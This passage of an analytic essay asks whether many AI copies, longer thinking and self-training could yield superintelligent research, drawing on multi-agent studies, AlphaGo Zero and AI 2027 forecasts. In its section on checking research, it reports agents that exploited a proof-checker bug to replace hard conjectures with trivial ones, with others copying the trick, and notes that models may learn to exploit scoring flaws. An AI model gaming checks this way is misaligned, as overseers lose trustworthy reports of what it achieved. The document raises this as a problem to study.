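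The company also has to know which idea is best. If its ratings have a correlation of r with the ideas' true quality, the idea it picks will, on average, be r times as far above average as the true best. Choosing from 10,000 ideas with r at 0.5 yields one that is 1.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.3 when choosing from 100 ideas with r at 0.9. Judging which ideas are good is a large part of research taste, so extra copies help a company most if it already has good taste. The copies could do the judging too, but then the selection is only as good as their judgment.

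*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared AI agents' solutions using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, and each side submits its best one, the first side wins ten times out of eleven. So making ten times as many attempts gains 400 points on any task. The same rule applied to the random-number contest that matched Jones's results in Hex.

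An agent can also spend its tokens on one long session, improving a single solution. On four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, agents kept improving throughout, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked early and then shrank. Eventually they would have gained more by starting fresh sessions, so at that point extra copies are more useful than further thought by the same copy, if someone can pick out the best result. But an Elo rating gives only the odds that one solution beats another, not how much better the winner is.

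### Averaging opinions

Often nobody can check an answer or rank the ideas in advance, for example when a company has to predict whether a training method that works on a small model will also work on a large one. The company can ask many copies and average their estimates, which cancels some of their errors but not the ones that all the copies share.

Suppose that a proportion c of the variance of each copy's error comes from something they all share, such as a misleading paper in their training data. This c is also the correlation between any two copies' errors. If one copy's error has a variance of 1, the error of the average of N copies has a variance of

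c + (1 − c) ÷ N

The average of M fully independent estimates would have a variance of 1 ÷ M. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the N copies are worth:

M = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)c)

With a correlation c of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones and 10,000 are worth about five. The limit is 1 ÷ c, however many copies there are, so a company that halves the correlation to 0.1 gains more than it could from adding any number of copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland's deduction for lost diversity in AI 2027 was meant to cover this problem.

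The table compares the three formulas for the same numbers of copies. The first two also assume that the copies' attempts or ideas are independent and that someone can pick out the right answer or the best idea.

| Copies | Chance of at least one success, if p is 1 in 1,000 | Best idea, in standard deviations above average | Independent estimates they are worth, if c is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |
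| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Voting can make a group less accurate than a single voter. If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But on a misleading question where each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Copies that agree may all have made the same mistake.

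A company with a fixed computing budget also has to choose between one agent that thinks for a long time and several that each think for less. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) studies this choice by assuming that an agent's performance rises, over some range, as a power of the computation it gets. In a simple case, each of N agents gets 1/N of the budget, so the useful signal in its answer shrinks by a factor of N^*a*, where *a* is that power. Averaging the N answers, if they are independent, improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N. Splitting the budget therefore helps only if *a* is below one half. If doubling an agent's thinking time nearly doubles its signal, the company should use one agent. Splitting helps even less when the agents' errors are correlated.

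It might seem that copies could correct one another's mistakes by discussing them. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted a single formula to 44 set-ups, including debates between models and models that review their own answers. The name comes from the French engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull together. The formula for the share of a team that effectively counts is

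R = 1 ÷ (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, N times R is the same as the formula for averaging, which has a fixed ceiling. If β is between 0 and 1, adding agents keeps helping, but by less and less. Estimates from teams of up to five agents predicted the results for teams of 30. On open-ended mathematics questions, β was close to 0 for agents that debated and about 0.25 for agents that corrected their own work.

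With c at 0.2, ten thousand copies would be equivalent to 5 independent ones if β is 0, but 50 if it is 0.25. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the 30 agents in the experiment. The paper attributes the difference to conformity, in which agents that read one another's answers come to share the same errors. A company that wants independent opinions should therefore collect them before the copies start talking to one another.

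The Erdős proofs give a rough idea of how much copies of one model differ. After what they called a superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of another also used three. Its two disproofs of a third conjecture were essentially the same. The attempts had different budgets and set-ups, which may explain some of this variety. They were also all successful, so they don't show how often copies make the same mistake, which affects how well averaging works.

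### What groups of people achieve

Psychologists applied the formula for repeated attempts to people long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1932, Marjorie Shaw found that groups of four solved puzzles much more often than individuals did. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out in 1955 that a group would do better even if its members gained nothing from working together, because it needs only one person who can solve the puzzle. A group's success is therefore evidence that collaboration helps only if the group beats the best of the same number of people working alone.

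Some groups do better than the best of an equal number of people working alone. In a 2006 study by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, students had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for by proposing sums and getting the answers back in letters. Groups of three, four and five did better than the best of as many individuals, but pairs only matched the better of two. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. A student who spotted a good strategy could show the others why it worked.

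Groups do worse at coming up with ideas. Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block found in 1958 that groups of four brainstorming together produced about half as many different ideas as four people working separately. Later researchers attributed this partly to people having to wait their turn to speak, which needn't affect AI copies.

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. Four young experts recommended moves, and players analysed the position together on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but even with expert advice it didn't beat the best individual. Many voters followed Irina Krush, one of the four experts, who worked closely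 with the forum's analysts, so most of the improvement probably came from finding and checking good suggestions rather than from averaging amateur opinions. One game can't show how much the size of the crowd helped.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a work disruptive if later works cited it without also citing the earlier work it was based on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. The same people produced less disruptive work in larger teams, so who joins large teams doesn't fully explain the pattern.

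This could be because large teams need to agree on a plan, and unusual ideas are harder to agree on. It could also be because projects that extend known results need more people and equipment. The measure of disruption also depends on citation habits. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a team of 50,000 agents would have 50,000 times the chance of finding a new direction. An AI company could avoid the problem by running thousands of small teams instead of one large one, but it would then need a good way to choose among their results.

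The non-profit research group Ought tested whether people can divide up the work of judging an argument. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers wrote short arguments, some valid and some not, for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Together they could identify some of the invalid arguments, because a false claim usually needed an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. The researchers thought better instructions and more varied evidence would help. Someone who sees only a fragment may lack the context needed to judge it, and this would also limit AI copies that each see only part of a project.

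### Dividing work among AI agents

Some projects hardly require any one copy to understand the whole. Genewein and colleagues mention the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, as an example of what AI could do in 2026. The port translated 500,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. Such a job divides well because agents can translate different files at the same time, and the old program defines what the new one has to do. It requires little research taste because the goal is so clear.

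*Agensh* (2026) measured how performance changes as more AI agents work together. Teams had six hours to reproduce existing software, and their score was the share of tests that their version passed. Across five programs, the average score rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, it rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024. Each doubling of the team on pandoc added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

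The larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour, while 8 agents needed an hour and a half. But every team had the same six hours, so the largest could use up to 1,024 times as much computation as the single agent. The experiment doesn't show what one agent would have achieved with that much computation.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) made the comparison fairer by giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and compute. It tested one single-agent design and four team designs in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, and mainly found that the design has to suit the task. An earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations, found that a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can study different documents separately. On a planning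 task in Minecraft, where each action depends on the ones before, every type of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. When the total number of tokens is fixed, messages between agents leave fewer tokens for working on the problem.

Coding seems to be somewhere in between. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a single agent using Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.51 at $2.81 per task, and the best team arrangement scored 0.56 at $4.93. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.36 alone, and a team of Haiku agents got the same score for twice the money. The lead agent in the Opus teams brought in fewer than two helpers per task on average, so these results mostly reflect how an agent performs when it can use a team but seldom does.

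A team of copies can work through more text than one copy can handle well in a single long session. A language model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and it may confuse similar passages when the text is long. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes Anthropic's research system, Claude Research, which uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one. Splitting the work lets the system use those extra tokens without putting everything into one overlong text. This may let each copy judge as well as it can, but it doesn't make any single copy a better judge.

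More agents also mean more overhead. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. That figure measures token use, not the quality of the result.

Testing whether numbers can replace quality requires comparing many copies of a weaker model with a single copy of a stronger one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) did this on eight tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and GPT-5.6 Sol. For the price of one Sol agent, the best arrangement of Qwen agents equalled or beat it on four tasks when Qwen's cost was based on chip rental, and on six when it was based on token prices. The Qwen agents did no better when both sides had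 five times as much to spend. Where the weaker model loses at equal cost, more copies might still catch up at a higher cost, or they might never do so. The eight tasks include designing algorithms and optimising code, where an agent can measure how good its solution is, so they favour the weaker model, as Tadepalli's distinction between single tasks and research as a whole would suggest.

*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for how research agents' scores depend on their number, N, and the time they have, t:

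score = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ depend on the task. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of the number of agents adds roughly the same amount to g once there are many of them, and each further point of score requires a larger increase in g than the last. The researchers chose the formula partly because its score approaches 100 as the number of agents grows, so it can't show whether enough agents would solve everything or whether scores would level off below 100.

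### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most striking result so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about ten thousand agents working at the same time, and that they could message one another. OpenAI's researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents between groups and passed on useful insights.

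OpenAI didn't try a single agent on the problem, so nobody knows how much the ten thousand agents added. A single agent might have needed years, or might never have found the proof. The human researchers also made some of the choices that call for research taste, such as which version each group worked on. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, which *Avalon-M1* also cites, has the closest thing to a controlled comparison. On 24-hour tasks, scores rose as teams grew from one agent to a hundred, but each additional agent helped less.

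OpenAI's agents had an advantage over those in older experiments because the company had trained them to work together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, called it "a very difficult thing to train". Such training could make coordination easier while leaving the agents just as likely to make the same errors as one another, and Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink.

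Without such training, large numbers of agents can achieve very little. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Together, the agents did no better at complex reasoning than single leading models, and they rarely combined information that different agents held. Most posts got no reply. Moltbook is a weak test of what a company could build, since nobody had organised the agents to solve problems. But it does show that a large population of agents isn't automatically a collective superintelligence, as Bostrom's definition by performance implies.

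In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents mostly help to solve problems faster, and that their value for solving harder problems falls off very quickly. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. The experiments with fixed budgets fit his view better than the Navier–Stokes result does. But he concedes that there is less data than he would like, and that most of it comes from teams of a hundred agents or fewer. Extrapolating from a hundred agents to a billion risks overstating or understating what they could do.

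### The case for a superintelligent collective

Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, and that adding computation alone fails on problems where the search grows too fast. But they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would fall short of ASI. They define ASI by comparison with large groups of experts. They see the main question as whether companies can keep adding enough computation to get there.

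Genewein and colleagues base this partly on human organisations, which solve problems that no single member could. AI organisations might do even better, because human ones lose so much in communication. A chief executive can't talk to every employee, so companies need layers of managers who each pass on only part of what they know. An AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to everyone. AI agents could also coordinate through markets, using prices and auctions instead of managers. The recent work on such collectives that Genewein and colleagues cite includes Toby Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026) and *Economy of Minds* (2026), by Qi and colleagues. They say this research examines how adding agents trades calendar time against total tokens, and how much the result depends on the task and the organisation.

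The argument is convincing for work that divides into parts, or where someone can check the results. It is weaker for judgment, because human organisations are made up of different people. Bostrom's MegaEarth has 700,000 scientists of Newton's rank because talent varies widely across its huge population. A million copies of one competent researcher all start with the same talent, so none is of Newton's rank unless the original was. Running the copies a thousand times faster doesn't change this, although it gives each more time to learn and try things.

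Genewein and colleagues think human groups owe their collective intelligence to working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Today's AI teams benefit mostly from working in parallel. Their members are usually the same general-purpose model with different instructions, so any specialisation is often superficial. Genewein and colleagues call it "an open research question" whether such a team can achieve more together than its members could separately.

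A company can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions, tools and reading, or it can combine models from different developers. It could also train some copies as specialists and then run as many of each as it needs. But copies that differ can't share what they learn as directly as identical ones, and they are more likely to misunderstand one another. Different instructions alone may not remove errors that come from the training data, because every copy still has the same weights.

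Before relying on a large team of copies, a company could ask many of them to predict the results of experiments, then run the experiments and calculate c, the correlation between the copies' errors. If c were 0.2, a vote among a million copies would be worth about as much as a vote among five independent researchers of the same ability, and if c were 0.001, about as much as a vote among nearly a thousand.

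## Can training turn extra speed and copies into a better mind?

Copies of a model all have the same weights, which limits what a team of them can do. But if one copy thinking for a long time, or a thousand copies working together, can find better answers than the model gives right away, the model's developer can change those weights by training the next version on the better answers.

A model uses extra computation on many problems, and some kind of check separates the good results from the bad ones. Training on the good results changes the weights so that the model tends to give such answers immediately. The process then repeats with the improved model, which should get better results than before from the same amount of extra computation.

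The loop depends on the check. If the check accepts a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then among the accepted answers

odds of being right = original odds × a ÷ b

If a model is right 10% of the time, its odds of being right are 1 to 9. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by nine, so half of the accepted answers are right. If training on the accepted answers makes the model right half the time, a second round of the same kind raises that to 90%. A check that accepts right and wrong answers equally often leaves the model at 10%, however many copies the company runs. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unselected output stop improving and can get worse.

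### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

The clearest success of this loop is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It started with random play and improved by playing against itself (Google DeepMind, 2017).

Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses both outputs to explore how the game might continue. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce this error for each position:

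error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of the search's effort that went to that move. The sum runs over all the moves, and the full formula also has a small penalty for large weights. The network learns to predict both the winner and the outcome of its own search. The program "becomes its own teacher", as *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* puts it, because a better network guides a better search, which gives the network something better to learn from.

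The paper reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the final program with search and 3,055 without it. That gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, so search still mattered a great deal after training. But AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated only 3,144 with search. AlphaGo Zero's network would win about three games in eight against it, on average, without using search at all. Training had taught the network to judge immediately most of what the older program worked out by looking ahead, though some of the gain came from a better network design.

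Extra thinking time alone would probably not have done this. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a network with fixed weights gained less and less from larger searches. Training the network on the results of its searches improves it, so the next search starts with a better network.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied AlphaZero, the more general version that Jones used for Hex, to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Earlier chess programs had relied heavily on human work specific to chess, so this showed that the loop needs little knowledge of the particular game. It does need the rules, so that the program can play millions of games against itself, and each game must have a definite result.

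### Questions without a winner

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar loop, which he called iterated amplification, for tasks that have no built-in score. A person who faces a question too hard for the model breaks it into smaller questions, gives these to copies of the model and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can use copies of the improved model to take on a harder question. The person and the copies together do what the search does in AlphaGo Zero. Genewein and colleagues describe the method as a possible way to increase a model's abilities while keeping it aligned with what people want.

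If every question splits into ten equal parts and the model starts out able to do one hour's work, three rounds would bring it to a thousand hours. But if the model gets 95% of the smaller questions right and the person needs all ten answers, the combined answer is right only 60% of the time. A model trained to be right 60% of the time would get all ten parts of the next question right only 0.6% of the time. The method therefore works only if the person, or other copies, can find and correct most of the mistakes in each round.

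Iterated amplification also works only for questions that can be broken into smaller ones. Christiano and his colleagues tested it in 2018 on simple algorithmic problems that they already knew how to break down. Ought's experiments with film reviews were closer to real judgment, and their results were mixed.

### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

AI companies already run a version of the loop on language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often consist of such tasks, have begun to use at least as much computation as the initial training on text.

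Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models trained this way with their base models. They gave each model *k* attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when *k* was large.

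An invented example shows how both can be true. A base model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 problems and a 1% chance on each of 50 others. Training raises its chance on the first 50 to 90% but stops it from using the unusual approaches that sometimes solved the others, so its chance on those falls to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model |
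|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 11 | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. If so, this training is closer to a gain in speed than in quality, because the trained models solve no more problems than the base models can with enough attempts.

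They found that distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning. But a company that already has the best model has no stronger teacher, so it has to make one from that model and extra computation, as AlphaGo Zero did with its search.

Nvidia researchers reached a different conclusion about reinforcement learning in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model never solved in any of its attempts. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. The dispute continued in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argued that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the problems follow a curriculum, a planned order that usually runs from easy to hard.

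Both sets of results could be right about the training they examined. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem will almost certainly fail a thousand times in a row, so training has no success to reinforce. If practice on easier problems first raises the chance to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts will produce about ten successes. A short training run on a fixed set of problems may therefore only make the model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve, while a longer run through well-chosen, progressively harder problems can teach it to solve new ones.

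Results from the leading models can't easily settle this question. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly proved Erdős conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to prove, but the two models may differ in much more than their reinforcement learning.

### Who checks the research?

Research gives slower and less certain feedback than Go. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. A company running a thousand day-long experiments at a time would need more than 13 years to collect as many results. Each result would also be a poor guide to research taste, because a good idea can fail in a badly designed test, and a direction that looks unpromising for a year may turn out to be right.

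Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of a fast, trustworthy check, which they call the evaluation problem, one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Intensive training soon exhausts a fixed set of tests, and a model may then learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. People can no longer grade a model's work by comparing it with their own once the model is better than they are.

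More copies don't solve this. Suppose that 2% of a model's research proposals are excellent, 10% only look excellent, and the judges accept both kinds and reject the rest. Training on the accepted proposals would raise the share of excellent ones from 2% to 17%. But another round would add nothing, because the judges can't distinguish the excellent proposals from those that only look excellent. A million copies would produce far more proposals, but in the same proportions.

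AI agents can cheat even in mathematics, which has automatic proof checkers. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents warned the rest, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study thought the cheating could have been contained if these agents had been able to punish it or call in a person. These powers would help against cheating that another agent can recognise, but not against an honest mistake that every copy makes.

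Expert opinion is the most obvious substitute for an objective score. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers often disagreed, so Anthropic kept only the cases where they agreed. Training on such judgments could bring a model up to the experts' level, but a model with better judgment would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

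Another approach is to grade a model's predictions against what later happened. *Proof of Time* gives a model the evidence available at some date and has it predict later citations, peer-review awards, changes in researchers' interests and benchmark results. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested training on similar tasks, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs or, for a model whose training data ends six months ago, picking out the most promising breakthroughs since then. Nobody has to judge the model's reasoning, so this feedback could in principle reward judgment above the human level. An AI company could also use years of its own experiments.

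However, citations partly measure popularity, and the record contains results only for ideas that somebody tried. A model trained on it would learn little about the value of directions that everyone ignored, where better judgment might matter most. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the lack of correct answers for research tasks could be "a huge conceptual blocker", but noted that many coding tasks, such as writing clean and secure code, are also hard to score. They gave a 30% chance that going from a superhuman coder to a SAR would need new science rather than more engineering.

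There is early evidence that models can acquire research taste where outcomes are measurable. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the forecaster Brendan Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was about as good as "expert humans" on these tasks. If the finding holds up, models already have human-level taste on such tasks or soon will. It doesn't show that the same training would make models better than the experts, or that it would carry over to choosing a research programme.

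Genewein and colleagues propose having AI systems create new tests as fast as models outgrow the old ones. For example, one model could set problems for another to solve, or models could compete directly, so that their opponents get stronger as they improve. They also suggest using open-ended goals that require general ability, such as scientific progress. But such goals give little feedback, and it comes slowly. Competition would bring back some of what made Go easy to learn, but only if something other than another model's opinion decides who won.

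### Can a model form concepts that people lack?

A better check might still not be enough if the model can't think of the right idea. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier, after an argument by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from text in which people have already turned their experience into concepts. The models may be able to recombine these concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. In that case, they would surpass people only in speed and memory.

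The report discusses what a modern model could do if all its training text came from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

This is plausible, but the comparison is unfair to the model. People who started from the same knowledge did reach general relativity, but they had centuries of observation and experiment along the way. A person who could only reread the old books would probably have failed too. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, and it still developed ways of playing that went beyond traditional Go knowledge. But it could act in the world of the game, which is far simpler than ours.

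Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that models may have to form concepts from raw data and test them by acting. In most sciences, the speed of physical experiments would then limit progress. AI research is a more favourable case because it studies the behaviour of computer programs, which an AI can observe and change directly, though the experiments still take time and chips. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AIs might far exceed human level even if no single AI could cross the barrier.

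### Inventing a better way to learn

So far, the learning method has stayed the same while the weights improved. Many fast researchers of human quality could also use their indirect reach to look for a better method, as people did when they built programs that could beat them at games.

In AI 2027, this is the step from SAR to SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long the company's human staff would need for it, without help from AI and without more chips. They assumed that about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, would lie behind the first AI to match the company's median researcher. Matching the best researcher would take people another five years, so total effort would grow by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. The step from there to an SIAR is twice as large, so total effort would have to grow by that factor twice more:

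15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the progress multiplier rises from the SAR's 25 to the SIAR's 250 by a constant percentage with each equal share of the work, the 19 years shrink to

(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years

That matches the median from their simulation, a little under four months. The 80% interval runs from about two weeks (0.04 years) to 56 years. They estimated the other steps in a similar way.

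| Step | Human staff alone, median and 80% interval | With AI doing research, median and 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years (0.01 to more than 100) |

The estimate for SAR to SIAR depends heavily on the guess of five years. If people needed ten years to get from the median researcher's level to the best one's, the next step would take people 60 years and the AIs almost one year. Three forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of one year for the step, although they thought people alone would need only 11.5 years. They seem to have expected much less help from AI than Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

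In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness was the difficulty of knowing how to ask how long people would need. Applying the answer above the human range raises another problem. The company can train its models on the best researcher's work and ask that researcher to judge the results, but only up to that researcher's level. Yet the formula assumes that, beyond this level, improving skill by a given ratio still takes the same percentage increase in total effort.

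The newer model from the AI Futures Project includes growth in chip supply and produces a wide range of outcomes. In some simulations, AI goes from SAR to ASI within months. In others, the intelligence explosion dies down and ASI arrives only after computing power has grown. The fastest cases usually require research taste to improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to ASI in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on how fast this stage would go than on when it would begin.

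The August 2026 update added a delay that the earlier version left out. A better learning method doesn't improve the AI researchers until the company has trained a new model with it. If each training run takes a month, six successive generations take at least half a year, however fast the researchers think. Including this delay made the forecast somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for other delays the forecasting model might have missed. Lifland and Kokotajlo still expect this stage to go faster than the forecasting model predicts.

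## How far above the best researcher could judgment go?

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is possible only if research can be done much better than the best people do it now. There is surely some room for improvement, but a forecast requires a numerical estimate of how much, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had little data to base one on.

### A survey of eight people

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of four. The median answer was 6.25, and the figure for research taste alone, without engineering skill, was 3.25.

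For the SIAR they used the lower figure, because by that stage AIs would do the engineering so quickly that the choice of experiments might be the main limit. An SIAR is two median-to-best gaps above the best researcher, so its advantage is

3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 10.6

They rounded this to 10 and multiplied it by the SAR's progress multiplier of 25 to get 250 for the SIAR. For artificial superintelligence, they multiplied by a further eight to get 2,000.

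Squaring the gap magnifies any error in it. The SIAR's multiplier is 100 if the best researchers' taste is worth twice the median researcher's, and 625 if it is worth five times the median's. Eight answers aren't enough to rule out either figure, especially since they came from friends of the forecasters and were guesses about a hypothetical company.

Luck and credit probably make the best researchers look better than they are. Someone whose project happens to succeed gets more chips, stronger colleagues and first choice of the next project. Suppose the person with the best record at a company has achieved 3.25 times as much as the median researcher, and half of the variation in records, on a logarithmic scale, comes from luck. Then that person's skill is, on average, only √3.25, or 1.8, times the median. Two gaps of that size multiply to 3.25 instead of 10, which gives an SIAR multiplier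 of about 80.

People who work with top researchers every day can partly tell their skill from their luck. Kokotajlo and Lifland also relied on conversations with researchers and on the very high pay that AI companies offer their top staff. But the companies also have trouble telling skill from luck when they decide whom to pay, and they may pay partly to keep someone from joining a rival.

### The argument from the human range

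Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that an AI's experiment selection alone could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best human's. That is nearly six gaps of 3.25x multiplied together, whereas the SIAR requires only two.

Kokotajlo and Lifland began with how widely people differ. They estimated that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. The average person could hardly do AI research at all. The distribution appears to have a heavy tail, meaning that people far above the average are more common than on a bell curve, and they saw no sign that it was approaching a limit.

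They guessed how far the tail extends by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. In the same way, the best research skill possible for a human might be as far above today's top researchers as they are above their ordinary colleagues. They suggested that among the people of a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have about ten times the taste of the best person alive, roughly the level of an SIAR.

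Whether a million Earths would be enough depends on the exact shape of the tail. Suppose each Earth has one AI company with 1,000 researchers, the best of whom has 3.25 times the median researcher's taste.

| Shape of the distribution | Best of 1,000 Earths, compared with the best of one | Best of a million Earths |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | About 2 times as good | About 3 times as good |
| Power law, which has a heavier tail | About 4 times as good | About 14 times as good |

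The guess of ten fits a power law better, but Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a lognormal distribution elsewhere in the same forecast. The survey can't show which distribution is right, because it measured only one gap.

Human variation may also be the wrong guide to how far judgment could go. The gap between an ordinary runner and an Olympic sprinter can't be used to predict the top speed of a car. Similarly, AI judgment could exceed that of the best researchers by far more than the tail of any human distribution suggests, and Kokotajlo and Lifland leaned towards that view. All possible humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. An army of SIARs could try different brain sizes, architectures and ways of learning, and the human brain has known inefficiencies. But if the limit on judgment comes from the problem being studied, a very different mind could still run into it.

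They admitted that all this was highly speculative, and compared forecasters to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can't stand and then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. They wanted to claim with confidence only that the limit of ability probably isn't exactly at the level of the best human measured so far. That claim is convincing, but it would also be true if AI became twice as good as the best researcher and then never improved.

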